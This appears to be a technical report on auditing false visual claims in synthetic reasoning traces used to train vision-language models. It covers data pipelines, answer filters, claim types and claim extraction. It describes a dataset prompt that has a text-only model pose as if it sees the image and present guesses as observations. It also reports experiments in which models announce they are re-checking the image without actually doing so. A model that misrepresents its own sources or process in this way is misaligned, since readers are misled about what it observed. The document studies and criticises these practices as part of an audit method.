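# Auditing the visual claims in synthetic multimodal reasoning traces

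## How false visual claims enter synthetic reasoning traces

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Many recent VLMs write a reasoning trace before they answer, a series of steps in which the model describes the image, draws inferences from it and sometimes corrects earlier steps. Developers usually train models to do this in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example traces word by word. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own traces and is rewarded for good ones, mostly those that end in the right answer. Researchers call the SFT stage a "cold start" when its main purpose is to prepare the model for RL.

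A visual claim is a statement in a trace that can be checked against the image. A hallucination is text that the image contradicts or does not support, such as a mention of a dog that is not there or a wrong reading of a bar's height in a chart. A VLM can hallucinate for other reasons, but it can also learn false claims from the example traces, and one popular way of making these traces can easily introduce them. Many developers wanted to copy the reasoning style of DeepSeek-R1, which reads only text, so they had a VLM describe each image, gave R1 the description, and paired R1's trace with the image as if R1 had seen it. The result is a caption-bridged trace.

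The main reason for not letting the VLM write the whole trace is that VLMs wrote short, linear rationales with little doubt or checking. The word "Wait" occurs 2,300 times in LLaVA-CoT, an earlier collection of 100,000 examples, and 585,719 times in the 200,000 caption-bridged traces that *Vision-R1* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) made with R1's help.

### Reasoning from a description

Huang and colleagues call their method "modality bridging". They took questions about images from LLaVA-CoT and a second collection, Mulberry, and used Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the VLM. For each question the pipeline runs like this:

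1. The VLM receives the image, the question and the correct answer, and writes a first rationale containing a description and some reasoning.
2. The VLM receives the image and question again, now with that rationale, and writes a detailed description. The prompt asks for every detail that someone would need to answer correctly.
3. DeepSeek-R1 receives the description and the question, and writes a trace and an answer.
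4. The pipeline keeps the trace if its answer agrees with the known one.
5. Rules remove logically inconsistent samples and replace some words "for semantic coherence". Huang and colleagues do not spell out the rules or list the words.
6. The surviving text joins the original image as a training example.

The pipeline includes the first rationale because a VLM that only describes an image has no information about which details the question depends on. But the VLM that writes this rationale already has the answer, and nothing in the pipeline stops it from describing details that the answer implies but the image doesn't show. Huang and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

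Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, built their dataset VLAA-Thinking in a similar way. GPT-4o captions each image, and R1 writes the trace from the caption and any extra information the source dataset offers. For CLEVR-Math, a set of computer-drawn scenes of colored solids, that information is the instructions for generating the scene. Another language model then rewrites the trace to remove references to a caption, and the pipeline drops samples in which the rewriting changed sentence length by more than 15 words.

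The last filter in VLAA-Thinking, called "automated verification", checks only the answer. The prompt gives GPT-3.5-Turbo the correct answer and the pipeline's output and asks whether they agree, yes or no. It is unclear from the description of this step whether the output field holds the entire trace, but even if it does, the verifier can't check the visual claims because the prompt includes neither the image nor the caption.

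Not all of VLAA-Thinking is caption-bridged. Of its 126,413 SFT examples, 46,969 come directly from LLaVA-CoT, so an audit should separate the two groups before computing a rate.

### Letting a model that sees the image go first

In *LongPerceptualThoughts*, Liao, Elflein and colleagues (2025) were concerned with a different problem, which is that training a VLM on traces R1 writes from scratch can damage it, because those traces read nothing like the VLM's own output. They instead let the VLM begin each trace and have a text-only model continue it.

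They start with 500 images from DOCCI, a dataset in which people wrote long, dense descriptions of photographs. GPT-4o-mini turns the descriptions into 4,590 multiple-choice questions with answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that will later be fine-tuned, looks at the image and writes a short thought *z*₁ and an answer *a*₁. Then R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a text-only reasoner, receives the description and the question, with *z*₁ already in place as the beginning of its own thinking and a cue *m* such as "Wait," or "Hmm," after it. It carries on with a second thought *z*₂ and an answer *a*₂. The finished trace is

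*Z* = *z*₁ ⊕ *m* ⊕ *z*₂

where ⊕ joins texts end to end. Only *z*₁ comes from a model that had the image.

The SFT set of 30,295 examples contains single thoughts that reached the right answer (*z*₁⁺), pairs of such thoughts (*z*₁⁺ ⊕ *z*₂⁺), and pairs in which the first thought reached a wrong answer and the second reached the right one (*z*₁⁻ ⊕ *z*₂⁺). Liao and colleagues include the last kind on purpose because backtracking is one of the behaviors they want to teach. The VLM therefore also trains on first thoughts that reached wrong answers.

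Acuna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Grounded Thoughts*, scaled the same scheme to more than a million questions. They found that a language model working from captions alone keeps asking about the same few prominent objects, so they ran an object detector over each image and added its labels and box coordinates to the prompt. This produced about 750,000 simple questions. A language model then merged up to five of these at a time into about 251,000 harder ones. A language model also checks each simple question for factual correctness and sound logic, and a hard question enters the dataset only if the model that composed it answers it consistently (a threshold of 0.8). Both checks work on text, and consistency is a weak test of truth because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

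No paper in this group isolates the effect of false claims in such traces, and the evidence on caption-bridged traces in general is mixed. Huang and colleagues' 7B model averaged 55.4% on three math benchmarks with the cold start, against 51.8% for the same RL recipe without it. Chen and colleagues found the opposite. In their study, 25,000 SFT examples before RL lowered a 7B model's average on six benchmarks from 32.5% to 19.8%. They attribute this to the imitation of hesitant, long-winded reasoning, but do not test whether the visual content was at fault.

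Liao and colleagues come closest to naming the problem when they suspect "noisy or erroneous tokens" in their data. SFT on their traces raised average accuracy on five vision benchmarks by only about 1.4 points, nearly all of it from a single benchmark. A second round of training, on pairs that teach the model to prefer a recovered trace to its failed opening, brought the gain to 3.4 points. That result fits their suspicion, but it could also have several other explanations, including that the same pairs teach the model to be brief.

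### Where the errors come in

The captioner can get the image wrong. A text-only reasoner cannot check the caption against the image, so it will repeat the mistake as fact. Chen and colleagues kept GeoQA170K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams, out of their SFT data because of "persistent hallucination issues during captioning". They still used it for RL, where the model writes its own traces and needs only a question with a checkable answer. The captioning errors in GeoQA170K were bad enough for the team to notice. A lower rate of the same errors in the other datasets would be much harder to spot, and no later step in the pipeline checks for them. Human-written descriptions such as DOCCI's should reduce the risk, though people misdescribe photographs too, and the detector labels in Long Grounded Thoughts are another possible source of error.

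A caption can also be accurate but omit a detail, which the reasoner may then supply itself. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a plain description of a bar chart of infant mortality in Kiribati mentioned that each bar had its rate written above it, but didn't give the rates. After some back-and-forth about the missing rates, R1's output gave 34.2 for 2019 "as per real data" and noted that this was an assumption. The chart shows 40.1, and a fuller description, written with the help of the first rationale, included that figure.

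This case is benign because R1 wrote that it was guessing, and the wrong value was also the wrong answer, so the answer filter would have removed the trace. The prompt for VLAA-Thinking makes R1 much less likely to disclose a guess. It instructs R1 that it has advanced visual perception, that it must never mention reading a caption, and that it should infer spatial relationships and numerical properties from the "perceived" image. Where information is unclear, R1 should respond as though its eyesight were the limit, with phrases like "It appears that". If R1 follows these instructions, it cannot write that the caption doesn't give the cup's position. It can either avoid the subject or present a guess as an uncertain observation. An auditor should therefore not take "it appears" in one of these traces as a sign that part of the image is blurry.

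In the two datasets where a VLM writes the opening thought, that thought may misdescribe the image. One trace, for example, begins by finding a pattern of stars on the strings of a tennis racket that is actually decorated with a smiley face. The text-only model that continues the trace can correct such an error only if the image description covers the relevant detail. If the opening mentions a red mug and the description doesn't mention a mug, the model has no basis for correcting the error and may well go on to reason about the mug.

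False visual claims can also enter through the answer key. In LongPerceptualThoughts and Long Grounded Thoughts, a language model derives the "correct" answers from image descriptions. If a blue door is described as green, the key will probably list green as the correct answer. The text-only reasoner reads the same description and also answers green. The filter then passes the trace because the answers match, but the match shows only that the two models read the same text in the same way.

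An auditor usually can't tell from the finished trace alone which of these things went wrong. Distinguishing a captioner's error from a reasoner's requires both the caption and the image.

### What a matching answer tests

All four pipelines use the final answer to separate good traces from bad. They do so because comparing answers takes little compute, and a text-only trace about an image that R1 has misunderstood will often reach a wrong answer. Across the source datasets that Chen and colleagues put through R1, 138,895 of 197,182 questions, or about 70%, remained after filtering, with some of the losses due to the rule on sentence length.

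How much this does for the visual claims depends on how strongly the claims bear on the answer. Let *f* be the share of traces with at least one false visual claim, *r*₁ the chance that such a trace ends in the right answer, and *r*₀ the same chance for the other traces. After filtering, the share of traces with a false claim is

*f r*₁ / (*f r*₁ + (1 − *f*) *r*₀)

In a hypothetical example, if 30% of traces contain a false claim, and 60% of those reach the right answer compared with 90% of the rest, keeping only traces with correct answers lowers the share with a false claim from 30% to 22%. If the false claims don't affect whether the answer is right, *r*₁ equals *r*₀ and the share stays at 30%.

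There are several reasons to expect *r*₁ to be high. Long traces contain many incidental remarks, and a trace can give the correct number of cylinders while getting all their colors wrong. In a question with four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. This may help explain why survival in VLAA-Thinking was 94% for ArxivQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about scientific figures, and 32% for VizWiz, which consists of questions from blind people about their own photographs. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. In Vision-R1, the description can also reveal the answer, because the model that writes it has seen a rationale written with knowledge of the answer. The fuller Kiribati description, for example, gives the value of the 2019 bar as 40.1, which is the number the question asks for. R1 would almost certainly answer correctly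 even if the rest of the description were wrong.

When Acuna and colleagues sort opening thoughts into correct and incorrect for preference training, they infer each thought's correctness from the answer that came with it, without checking the thought itself. They acknowledge the shortcut, calling it "a reasonable approximation at scale". It may be reasonable for their purpose of raising benchmark accuracy, but it assumes that a thought accompanied by a correct answer describes the image correctly, which is what an audit of visual claims needs to check.

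The RL stage after the cold start in Vision-R1 does not check visual claims. The reward is 1 if the format and the final answer are both correct and 0 otherwise, so a correctly formatted trace with an invented visual detail and a right answer gets the same reward as one without the invented detail.

### Removing the traces of the caption

When a text-only model generates reasoning traces from an image description, the traces tend to refer to the description. This is a problem in training data because the finished VLM will have an image and no caption, so it should not learn to write "as the description says". Each team found a way to suppress such phrases.

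Chen and colleagues remove mentions of captions in two steps. Their prompt forbids R1 to mention captions, and a rewriting step removes any mentions that remain. Liao and colleagues filter out thoughts that contain any of thirteen banned words, including "description", "mentioned", "stated", "says" and "text". This filter must also discard some good traces, such as any that reports what a street sign says. At the scale of Long Grounded Thoughts, these mentions were frequent enough to waste a lot of output, so Acuna and colleagues enforce the ban during generation. They constrain decoding, the process by which the model picks its next words, with regular expressions, which are patterns that match unwanted phrases.

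The rewriting prompt in VLAA-Thinking gives the example of changing "The description says" to "The image shows", and instructs the rewriter not to alter the meaning otherwise. But this change does alter the meaning, because it turns a report about a text into a claim about the image. If the captioner miscounted, "The description says there are two red cylinders" is still true, but "The image shows two red cylinders" is false. The rewriter makes this change without access to the image. The same prompt also has "Based on the rationale" become "Based on the image", which presents another model's reasoning as something seen.

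Phrases about checking need the same caution. When R1 writes that it should look at the picture again, it can at most reread the description. A VLM that has learned the phrase does have the image, so it could actually be looking again. Acuna and colleagues show their trained model answering a question about which side of a dog a wristband is on. The model first reports that there is no dog, then notes that the user mentioned one, "re-examines" the image and reports a small dog on a paddleboard. The dog exists and the answer is right, but we can't tell from the trace whether the model found the dog in the pixels or took the hint from the question.

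Cleaning occasionally leaves in wording that shows a trace was written from a text description. In a CLEVR-Math sample from VLAA-Thinking, the task is to remove all the balls from a scene and count what remains. The trace goes through a blue sphere and three cylinders, then includes a check that there are "no other balls mentioned". Someone looking at a picture would have written "visible". Once a rewriter fixes that word too, the sentence reads like an observation, and only a comparison with the image can show whether it is correct.

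## Which statements in a trace are visual claims

In a trace, the model describes the image, but it also does arithmetic, recalls facts, and comments on the question or its own progress, often within a single sentence. An auditor has to pick out the visual claims from the rest.

A statement is a visual claim if someone could tell whether it is true from the image alone, without the question, the caption, or any knowledge beyond what anyone needs to read, count and name ordinary things. "The man is wearing a blue shirt" is a visual claim, but "The correct answer is A" is not, because checking it requires the question.

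In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) drew nearly the same distinction, but between whole sentences. Their prompt for a VLM that grades traces defines a perception sentence as one that "describes or interprets visual content from the image", and a reasoning sentence as one that draws conclusions beyond direct description. Only perception sentences can be faithful or unfaithful to the image. Two members of the team also labeled 300 traces by hand. The traces averaged 5.7 steps, of which one annotator counted 3.2 as perception and the other 3.4. The distinction therefore seems usable, although close averages can hide disagreement about particular sentences, and outsiders would probably apply the definition less consistently than its designers.

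### Statements that resemble visual claims

Inferences are the hardest statements to separate from visual claims. In a worked example from Uppaal and colleagues, the question asks which of two solutions in an image has more solutes. The trace gives Solution A five particles and Solution B four, then concludes that A has more. The annotation records two perception steps, one of them unfaithful, so one of the counts is wrong. The conclusion is treated as reasoning, even though anyone with the image could check whether A has more particles than B.

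Leaving the comparison out is sensible, because otherwise a single miscount would produce two errors. But an auditor can't rely on words like "so" and "since" to find inferences, because writers also use them to introduce new details. A better rule is to count a statement only if it adds something about the image that earlier statements don't imply.

Background knowledge is true or false regardless of what the image shows, but it becomes a visual claim when the writer uses it to fill a gap in the image. In the Kiribati example, the rate R1 recalled was a claim about the world. R1 also made a false claim about the chart when it used that rate as the height of the 2019 bar.

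Some statements in a trace come from the question. "How is the smaller tennis racket decorated within its strings?" presupposes that there are at least two rackets and that the smaller one is decorated. A trace that mentions "the smaller tennis racket" is only repeating this premise and should get no credit for finding a racket. The premise could be false, especially if a language model wrote the question from a description. If it is, the auditor should record an error in the question. If the model goes on to state the premise as its own observation, the statement becomes a claim of the trace.

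"Let me check the image again" reports an act of looking. The image can't show whether that act took place, so the sentence is not a visual claim. In a caption-bridged trace it is also untrue. Such phrases often introduce a visual claim, though, as in "I can see that there is a distinct pattern of stars". The auditor then ignores "I can see that" and checks whether the image shows a distinct pattern of stars.

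### Types of visual claim

Visual claims differ in how precisely the image settles them.

| Type | Example | What settles it | Where it becomes vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is a dog on the paddleboard. | Whether the image depicts one | Toys, drawings and reflections of dogs |
| Attribute | The man's shorts are red. | The object's visible properties | Borderline colors; words like "small" |
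| Count | Solution A has five particles. | Counting | Crowds and half-hidden objects |
| Spatial relation | The wristband is to the left of the dog. | The positions of both objects | "Near"; whether "left" is the viewer's or the dog's |
| Action | The woman is holding a paddle. | Visible pose and contact | Movement or intention in a still picture |
| Written text | The racket has "Wilson" on it. | The letters | Blurred or cropped lettering |
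| Diagram or chart value | The bar for 2019 stands at 40.1. | A printed label, or the axis | Bars without labels; drawings not to scale |

Claims about counts, written text and printed values usually have the clearest truth conditions, and claims that a familiar object is present are nearly as clear. Diagrams need a convention for conflicts between labels and appearance, because a side labeled 5 may look shorter than one labeled 4. In a geometry problem the label normally takes precedence, so a claim about length based on how the drawing looks is unsafe even when it is right. For a chart bar without a label, the auditor has to choose a tolerance. Reading a bar at 40.1 as 40 is surely good enough, but reading it as 38 may not be, depending on the scale of the axis.

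Spatial claims are common and often ambiguous. If a dog faces the viewer, an object on the viewer's left is on the dog's right, and the question may not specify which viewpoint to use. The checker should either choose a viewpoint in advance or mark the claim as undecidable.

The prompts behind the synthetic datasets can also lead to claims vaguer than anything in the table. Liao and colleagues told their question writer to include lighting and shadows that affect an image's mood. Acuna and colleagues asked for questions about an object's purpose, its role in the "scene narrative" and any "implied actions or processes". Traces that answer such questions will contain statements like "the lamp makes the room feel cozy" or "he is about to serve". Two careful people could disagree about either one. It is better to put these statements in a separate category, because a checker that has to label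 them true or false will report errors that are really disagreements about words.

An audit that checks only which objects exist would miss claims about counts, colors and spatial relations, which Uppaal and colleagues say most evaluations overlook. Acuna and colleagues analyzed model failures on two benchmarks and attributed 55.1% of them to misunderstood spatial relationships and 32.2% to misread context. These failures were wrong answers, not false sentences in traces, and "context" here includes an object's color, which is easy to check, and its function, which often isn't. Still, the figures suggest that spatial claims deserve particular attention.

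Auditors also have to choose whether to count false claims that are irrelevant to the question. When Uppaal and colleagues measure how faithful a trace is, their judge marks any perception sentence that misrepresents the image as unfaithful. When they use a model to decide whether to repair a trace, it may ignore errors in small background details. Counting every false claim makes more sense for an audit of training data, because the student model learns the irrelevant sentences too.

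### Claim status

Nearly every sentence in an image caption is an assertion, so mentioning a logo there normally means claiming that one is present. A reasoning trace, however, may mention a logo only to rule it out. An auditor therefore needs to record each claim's content and its status: asserted, considered as a possibility, denied, or asserted and later retracted.

Asserting a false claim is an error, and so is denying a true one. For example, "there is no dog" is an error if the picture shows a dog. A possibility that the trace raises without asserting or denying it is not an error, whether or not it is true. Hedged assertions are harder to classify, but it is safer to treat "It appears that" as an assertion, because the prompt for VLAA-Thinking encourages R1 to use the phrase when it lacks information.

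Corrections need careful reading too. In a prompt for repairing traces, Uppaal and colleagues give the example of replacing "She is wearing a scarf" with "She is wearing a hat". If both sentences appeared in one trace, a reader couldn't tell that the second withdraws the first without a phrase such as "I was wrong", because a woman can wear both. Another of their examples replaces a model's false report of a dog with the statement that no animals are present. That statement rules out more than a dog, so it would be false if there were a bird in the background.

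### Stars and a smiley face

The tennis-racket trace in LongPerceptualThoughts contains all of these statuses. The question asks how the smaller racket is decorated within its strings and offers a smiley face, a floral design, a logo and a pattern of stars. The answer key gives the smiley face. These are the main claims in the order in which they appear:

| Claim | Type | Status | Against the answer key |
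|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller racket has a pattern of stars within its strings. | Existence | Asserted, then retracted | False |
| The pattern is consistent across the strings. | Attribute | Asserted, then retracted by implication | False |
| The smaller racket has a smiley face within its strings. | Existence | Asserted | True |
| The smiley face is black. | Attribute | Asserted | Not covered |
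| The decoration is a logo. | Existence | Entertained, then denied | False, so the denial is right |
| The Wilson racket has a logo. | Existence | Asserted | Not covered |

The remark "Let me double-check" is not a visual claim because it reports an act of looking. The statement that the options include both A and C is not one either, because it is about the question.

The VLM that had the photograph wrote the first two claims. The text-only model, working from the description, wrote the others, including the correct one about the smiley face. When the text-only model wrote that it "got confused", it was therefore describing another model's mistake.

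Whether the stars should count as a hallucination depends partly on the purpose of the audit. A person who reads to the end comes away with the right idea of the racket, so an audit of the trace's final claims could reasonably ignore the stars. The mistake may also be useful for training. A model can't learn to correct itself from examples in which nothing goes wrong, which is why Liao and colleagues included wrong openings. Acuna and colleagues offer some indirect support. In their comparison on 750,000 examples, training on the VLM's short rationales alone gave worse results than training on bare answers, and only the longer traces continued by a text-only model brought a consistent gain. But those traces differ from the short ones in much more than their retractions, so the comparison doesn't show that retracted falsehoods caused the gain.

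The argument for counting the stars comes from how SFT works. Training lowers a loss that adds up over every word of the trace:

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*w*ₜ | image, question, *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the next word *w*ₜ, given the image, the question and the words so far. For the racket trace the sum splits into two parts:

−log *p*(stars | image, question) − log *p*(correction | image, question, stars)

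The first part teaches the model to write about stars when it sees a smiley face. The second part teaches it to correct itself once it has written about stars, but doesn't cancel what the first part taught. At test time the model may well reproduce the mistake without the correction.

The preference training that follows in LongPerceptualThoughts only partly changes this. Some pairs rank the recovered trace above its failed opening. The training objective depends on the difference between the two, and both begin with the same sentence about stars, so that sentence cancels out. Other pairs rank a correct opening above a wrong one, and these do make false openings less likely. But Liao and colleagues also add an SFT term with a weight of 0.5 to the objective. If that term covers the whole preferred trace, as is usual, the model trains on the sentence about stars again.

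How much harm this does is uncertain. Liao and colleagues mention earlier work in which erroneous tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) had only marginal effects. They add that some of this work used models with fewer than 300 million parameters and some concerned safety training, so the results don't carry over easily to a 7B VLM. To get the benefit without the risk, a developer could leave the false sentence in the trace but exclude it from the loss, so that the model learns only the correction.

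An audit of training data should count false visual claims that a trace later retracts, but in a separate category. Counting them as ordinary hallucinations makes a dataset with many self-corrections look worse than it is, while leaving them out hides sentences that the student model will learn to write. The choice can also change a hallucination score considerably.

A model can also retract a true claim and replace it with a false one, and the filters would not necessarily detect this. To check whether a trace supports its answer, Acuna and colleagues give a language model the question, the answer and only the last 30 words of the trace. A mistaken retraction about a side detail would pass this check, as would a false claim that was never retracted.

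### The dog on the paddleboard

The paddleboard trace in Long Grounded Thoughts comes from a model trained with SFT and reinforcement learning. It shows how that model behaves, so an audit can't include it when counting false claims in the dataset.

The question is which side of a dog a wristband is on. The trace begins with a description of two people on paddleboards, followed by claims that there is no dog and that the question's premise is wrong. It reverses course after noting that the user mentioned a dog.

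There is a dog in the picture, so the opening denial is false. An auditor who lists only the objects that a trace affirms will miss this error, because the list will contain only the dog, which is in the picture. The complaint about the question is inferred from the denial and adds no new claim. The remark that the user mentioned a dog is true, but it is about the question rather than the picture.

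In "There's a small dog sitting on the woman's board", the dog's presence counts as a visual claim because the model states it as an observation, even though the question had already mentioned the dog. The sentence also gives the dog's size, posture and location, none of which came from the question. An auditor would have to check each of these separately, but the answer key covers only the wristband's position.

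The next sentence in the trace is "So the dog is between the woman and the paddle." This doesn't follow from the earlier statements, which were only that the woman holds the paddle in her right hand and that the wristband is to the dog's left. By the rule about adding something new, it is a visual claim, but a judge that sorts sentences by their wording could easily misclassify it as reasoning because it starts with "So".

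Acuna and colleagues interpret the reversal as self-correction, in which the model's renewed attention to the dog leads to better reasoning. They may be right, but the hint in the question could also explain the reversal, and a guess about the wristband would be right half the time because there were only two possible answers. Locating the dog correctly would be somewhat better evidence that the model had found it in the image, though there were only two boards to choose from.

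### Truth to the image and use of the image

Whether a claim is true of the image is a separate question from whether the model used the image to reach it. In the racket trace, for example, a model given the photograph wrote the false claim about stars, while a model without the photograph wrote the true claim about the smiley face.

A third question is whether the model used the claim to reach its answer. Uppaal and colleagues point out that a VLM can answer directly from its internal representation of the input, with the written reasoning only justifying the answer afterward. Even a fully accurate trace may therefore have played no part in the decision.

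To find out whether a model uses the image, researchers have to change the image or look inside the model. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) did both in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* They built 800 pairs of images that look alike but have different correct answers to the same question. A model first reasons about one image. They then append a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", replace the image with its partner, and let the model continue. A model that looks again should detect that its earlier description no longer fits.

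Most of the time the models failed to detect the swap. The largest one tested, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 88.8% of questions correctly when it was given the second image from the start, but only 34.1% after a swap. Models trained for long reasoning lost more accuracy than ordinary instruction-following versions. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points, while the instruction-following version lost 17.9. The second images were not much harder than the first, since accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 6.3 points when the models were given them separately.

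Shi and colleagues have some evidence against the explanation that a model fails this test by looking again and then trusting its earlier text over what it saw. When a user asked for the second look in a new message, the same large model recovered to 85.4%, even with the same misleading text still in its input. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it produces the next word. The user's request raised attention to the image substantially, while the model's own announcement raised it only slightly. The questions came from benchmarks that consist largely of math and diagrams, and the researchers inserted the announcement themselves, so the results may not carry over fully to a model that decides on its own to look again at a photograph.

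The failure doesn't seem inevitable. In *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025), a model was trained specifically for visual reflection, and its attention to the image rose sharply after it wrote "Let's check the image again". *Reflect to Inform* (2026) describes a similar rise during reflection in a model trained to re-examine images, whereas the base model's attention to the image faded steadily as its reasoning lengthened. After SFT, the first stage of that training, the model still often produced reflections that added nothing. Both papers rely here on attention, which is weaker evidence than a swap because a model can attend to an image and still misread it or fail to use what it found.

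An audit works from the finished text and the image alone, so it can determine only whether a claim is true. It should pass the sentence about the smiley face, even though the writer never saw the racket. If the model trained on that trace later writes a true sentence about another racket, an audit should pass that too. Finding out whether the model used the image would take an experiment like the swap.

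## Extracting checkable claims from a long trace

An audit needs a list of claims that a checker can compare with the image one at a time. The extractor that makes this list is usually a prompted language model, and it needs only the text of the trace.

The method comes from two metrics for ordinary VLM answers. *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) splits an answer into small factual statements and checks each against the image. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a fixed list of objects and uses language models to decide which of them an answer claims are present. Traces need more than this because they are longer and contain more guesses and retractions.

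### From trace to claim table

The trace below is invented for illustration. The picture shows a table with two green apples to the left of an empty blue bowl, and no other fruit. The question is how many pieces of fruit there are.

1. Let me look at the table.
2. Two red apples lie to the left of a bowl.
3. It is blue, and it might hold some grapes.
4. Looking closer, it is empty.
5. There is a pear behind it.
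6. No, I was wrong about the pear.
7. The two apples are the only fruit, so the answer is 2.

Segmentation means cutting the text into numbered pieces, here sentences. Jing and colleagues cut at punctuation, which gives an average of 7.68 pieces per answer. Cutting at every period would split a chart value like 40.1 in two, so traces about charts need a better splitter. Long traces also have to go to the extractor in chunks. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) extracted claims from attempts at logic puzzles, which averaged 36,343 tokens for one model, Kimi K2. They process each chunk twice, once with fixed rules whose output a language model extends and once with a language model alone, then merge and screen the results. Their puzzles are text-only and a program can check most of the claims, so the pipeline would need changes for photographs,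 but extracting twice should reduce missed claims there too.

The extractor then drops sentences that report nothing about the image, such as sentence 1. FaithScore uses ChatGPT to label each piece as descriptive or analytical and keeps only the descriptive ones. ChatGPT's labels matched human labels for 90.7% of 1,382 pieces, against about 70% for LLaMA-7B, a small open model. But the scheme doesn't quite suit traces. It counts the second half of "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan" as analytical, so FaithScore doesn't check whether the bird is a swan. An audit that treats hedged assertions as claims should check it. It is safer to keep doubtful sentences at this stage, because a later step can discard a claim that isn't visual but can't recover a lost sentence.

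Developers who generate new traces can make extraction easier by having the model separate perception from reasoning. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) describes a prompt that makes the VLM write the two in separate tagged blocks. The traces in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) have a separate perception stage, which GPT-5.2 splits into claims. GPT-4o's traces yield nearly seven claims per item. Neither format helps with existing datasets, and a model can still introduce a new visual detail in a reasoning block.

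Splitting a sentence into atomic claims, each stating one checkable fact, is partly a matter of convention. Sentence 2 contains at least three claims: there are two apples, they are red, and they lie to the left of a bowl. FaithScore also lists the existence of each object, which adds "There are apples" and "There is a bowl". The prompt in *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) calls for the fewest claims possible and keeps a subject, verb and location together if they form one event, so it might leave sentence 2 whole. If only the color is wrong, the share of false claims could be 1 in 3, 1 in 5 or 1 in 1, so two audits are comparable only if they split sentences in the same way.

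The same prompt has a rule worth copying, which is to keep a clause whole if splitting it would distort its meaning. For example, "The man with the umbrella is on the left" should not become "A man has an umbrella" and "A man is on the left", because those two claims could be about different men.

Each claim also has to make sense alone, since a checker may not receive the rest of the trace. For example, "It is blue" becomes "The bowl is blue". Resolving references can go wrong even in short texts. One answer in the FaithScore data reads "The skateboard is positioned on a ramp, with the skateboarder standing on it", and the extracted fact is that the skateboarder is standing on a skateboard. But "it" could just as well be the ramp. When a picture contains several similar objects, a name alone doesn't identify one of them. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026)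 used a language model to list the objects that a trace relies on, each with a name and a context, such as "red car" and "in the back row". If a trace is split into chunks, the extractor should also receive a running list of these objects, because "it" may refer to something in an earlier chunk.

Next the extractor assigns each claim a type and a status, which records whether the claim is asserted, tentative or later retracted. Types are easy to request. A GPT-4 prompt in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) returns objects, attributes, relations and actions as separate fields. The prompt also has a field for content that a description only implies, but an audit should omit this field because it encourages the extractor to add claims that aren't in the trace. Status is harder because it can depend on a much later sentence. Berdoz and colleagues mark tentative claims separately, which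 distinguishes hypotheses from assertions, but finding retractions requires a further search of the whole trace.

Finally, the extractor merges repeated claims but records where each one occurs. Berdoz and colleagues record claim *c* in sentence *i* as a pair (*c*, *i*). They merge only "static" claims, because the truth of others, such as whether a column already has a 4, depends on how much of the puzzle the model has filled in. A photograph doesn't change, so the extractor can merge any two visual claims with the same content as long as it keeps their status history. Repetition is common in traces. Zhang and colleagues count 107,613 grounded mentions of 72,381 distinct objects in 19,909 traces, so about a third of the mentions are repeats. Recording positions lets an auditor count a repeated falsehood once, or count every sentence from which a student model would learn it.

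For the invented trace, this gives the following table.

| No. | Claim | Type | Status | Sentence | Against the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are two apples. | Count | Asserted | 2, 7 | True |
| 2 | The apples are red. | Attribute | Asserted | 2 | False |
| 3 | The apples lie to the left of the bowl. | Spatial relation | Asserted | 2 | True |
| 4 | The bowl is blue. | Attribute | Asserted | 3 | True |
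| 5 | The bowl holds grapes. | Existence | Entertained | 3 | False, but not an error |
| 6 | The bowl is empty. | Attribute | Asserted | 4 | True |
| 7 | There is a pear behind the bowl. | Existence | Asserted, then retracted | 5, 6 | False |
| 8 | There is fruit besides the two apples. | Existence | Denied | 7 | False, so the denial is right |

Sentence 4 also rules out the grapes, but claim 6 already covers that. Without the hypothesis and the retracted claim about the pear, the trace contains six claims, and one is wrong, an error rate of 17%. The pear claim is counted separately.

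### Objects, sentences and whole traces

An audit can also use larger or smaller units than atomic claims. Sentence 2 shows how much this matters.

| Unit | Result for sentence 2 | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object word | 0 of 2 false (apple, bowl) | Wrong colors, counts, positions and actions | Low with word matching |
| Atomic claim | 1 of 3 false | Anything lost in extraction, including which details belong together | An extraction step and one check per claim |
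| Sentence | 1 of 1 false | Which detail is wrong, and whether others are too | One judgment per perception sentence |
| Whole trace | At least one error | The number, type and place of the errors | One judgment, but on a long text |

The easiest way to find object words is to match the text against a list, as the image-caption metric CHAIR does with object classes and their synonyms. This produces some false matches, such as a chair in "toilet seat". CHAIR also counts hypothetical mentions as claims about the image. Kaul and colleagues note that when a VLM described a fruit store as inviting for shoppers, CHAIR reported a hallucinated person, although the description didn't place any shoppers in the picture.

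THRONE replaces the word matching with questions to language models. Three sizes of the open model FLAN-T5 read the text, without the image, and answer whether it says an object from each of 80 classes is present. Each model gets the question in three wordings, and a class gets a label only if all nine answers agree. This takes 720 answers per text, but the models are small enough to run on a single GPU. After checking 165 descriptions by hand, Kaul and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of THRONE's judgments were wrong, compared with 8.8% for CHAIR. Many of the remaining errors came from class definitions. The class "tv", for example, includes computer monitors, but a language model doesn't normally call a monitor a TV.

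This should work well for hypothetical mentions in a trace, but a single yes or no can't show that a claim was later reversed. The paddleboard trace includes a false denial that there is a dog, followed by a description of one. The right answer for the whole text is yes, which doesn't record the denial. Asking about each sentence separately would preserve it but require 720 questions per sentence.

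Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, extract objects step by step for a metric called FaithEvi, but they join the question to each step before extraction, so an object mentioned only in the question could be wrongly listed as one of the model's claims.

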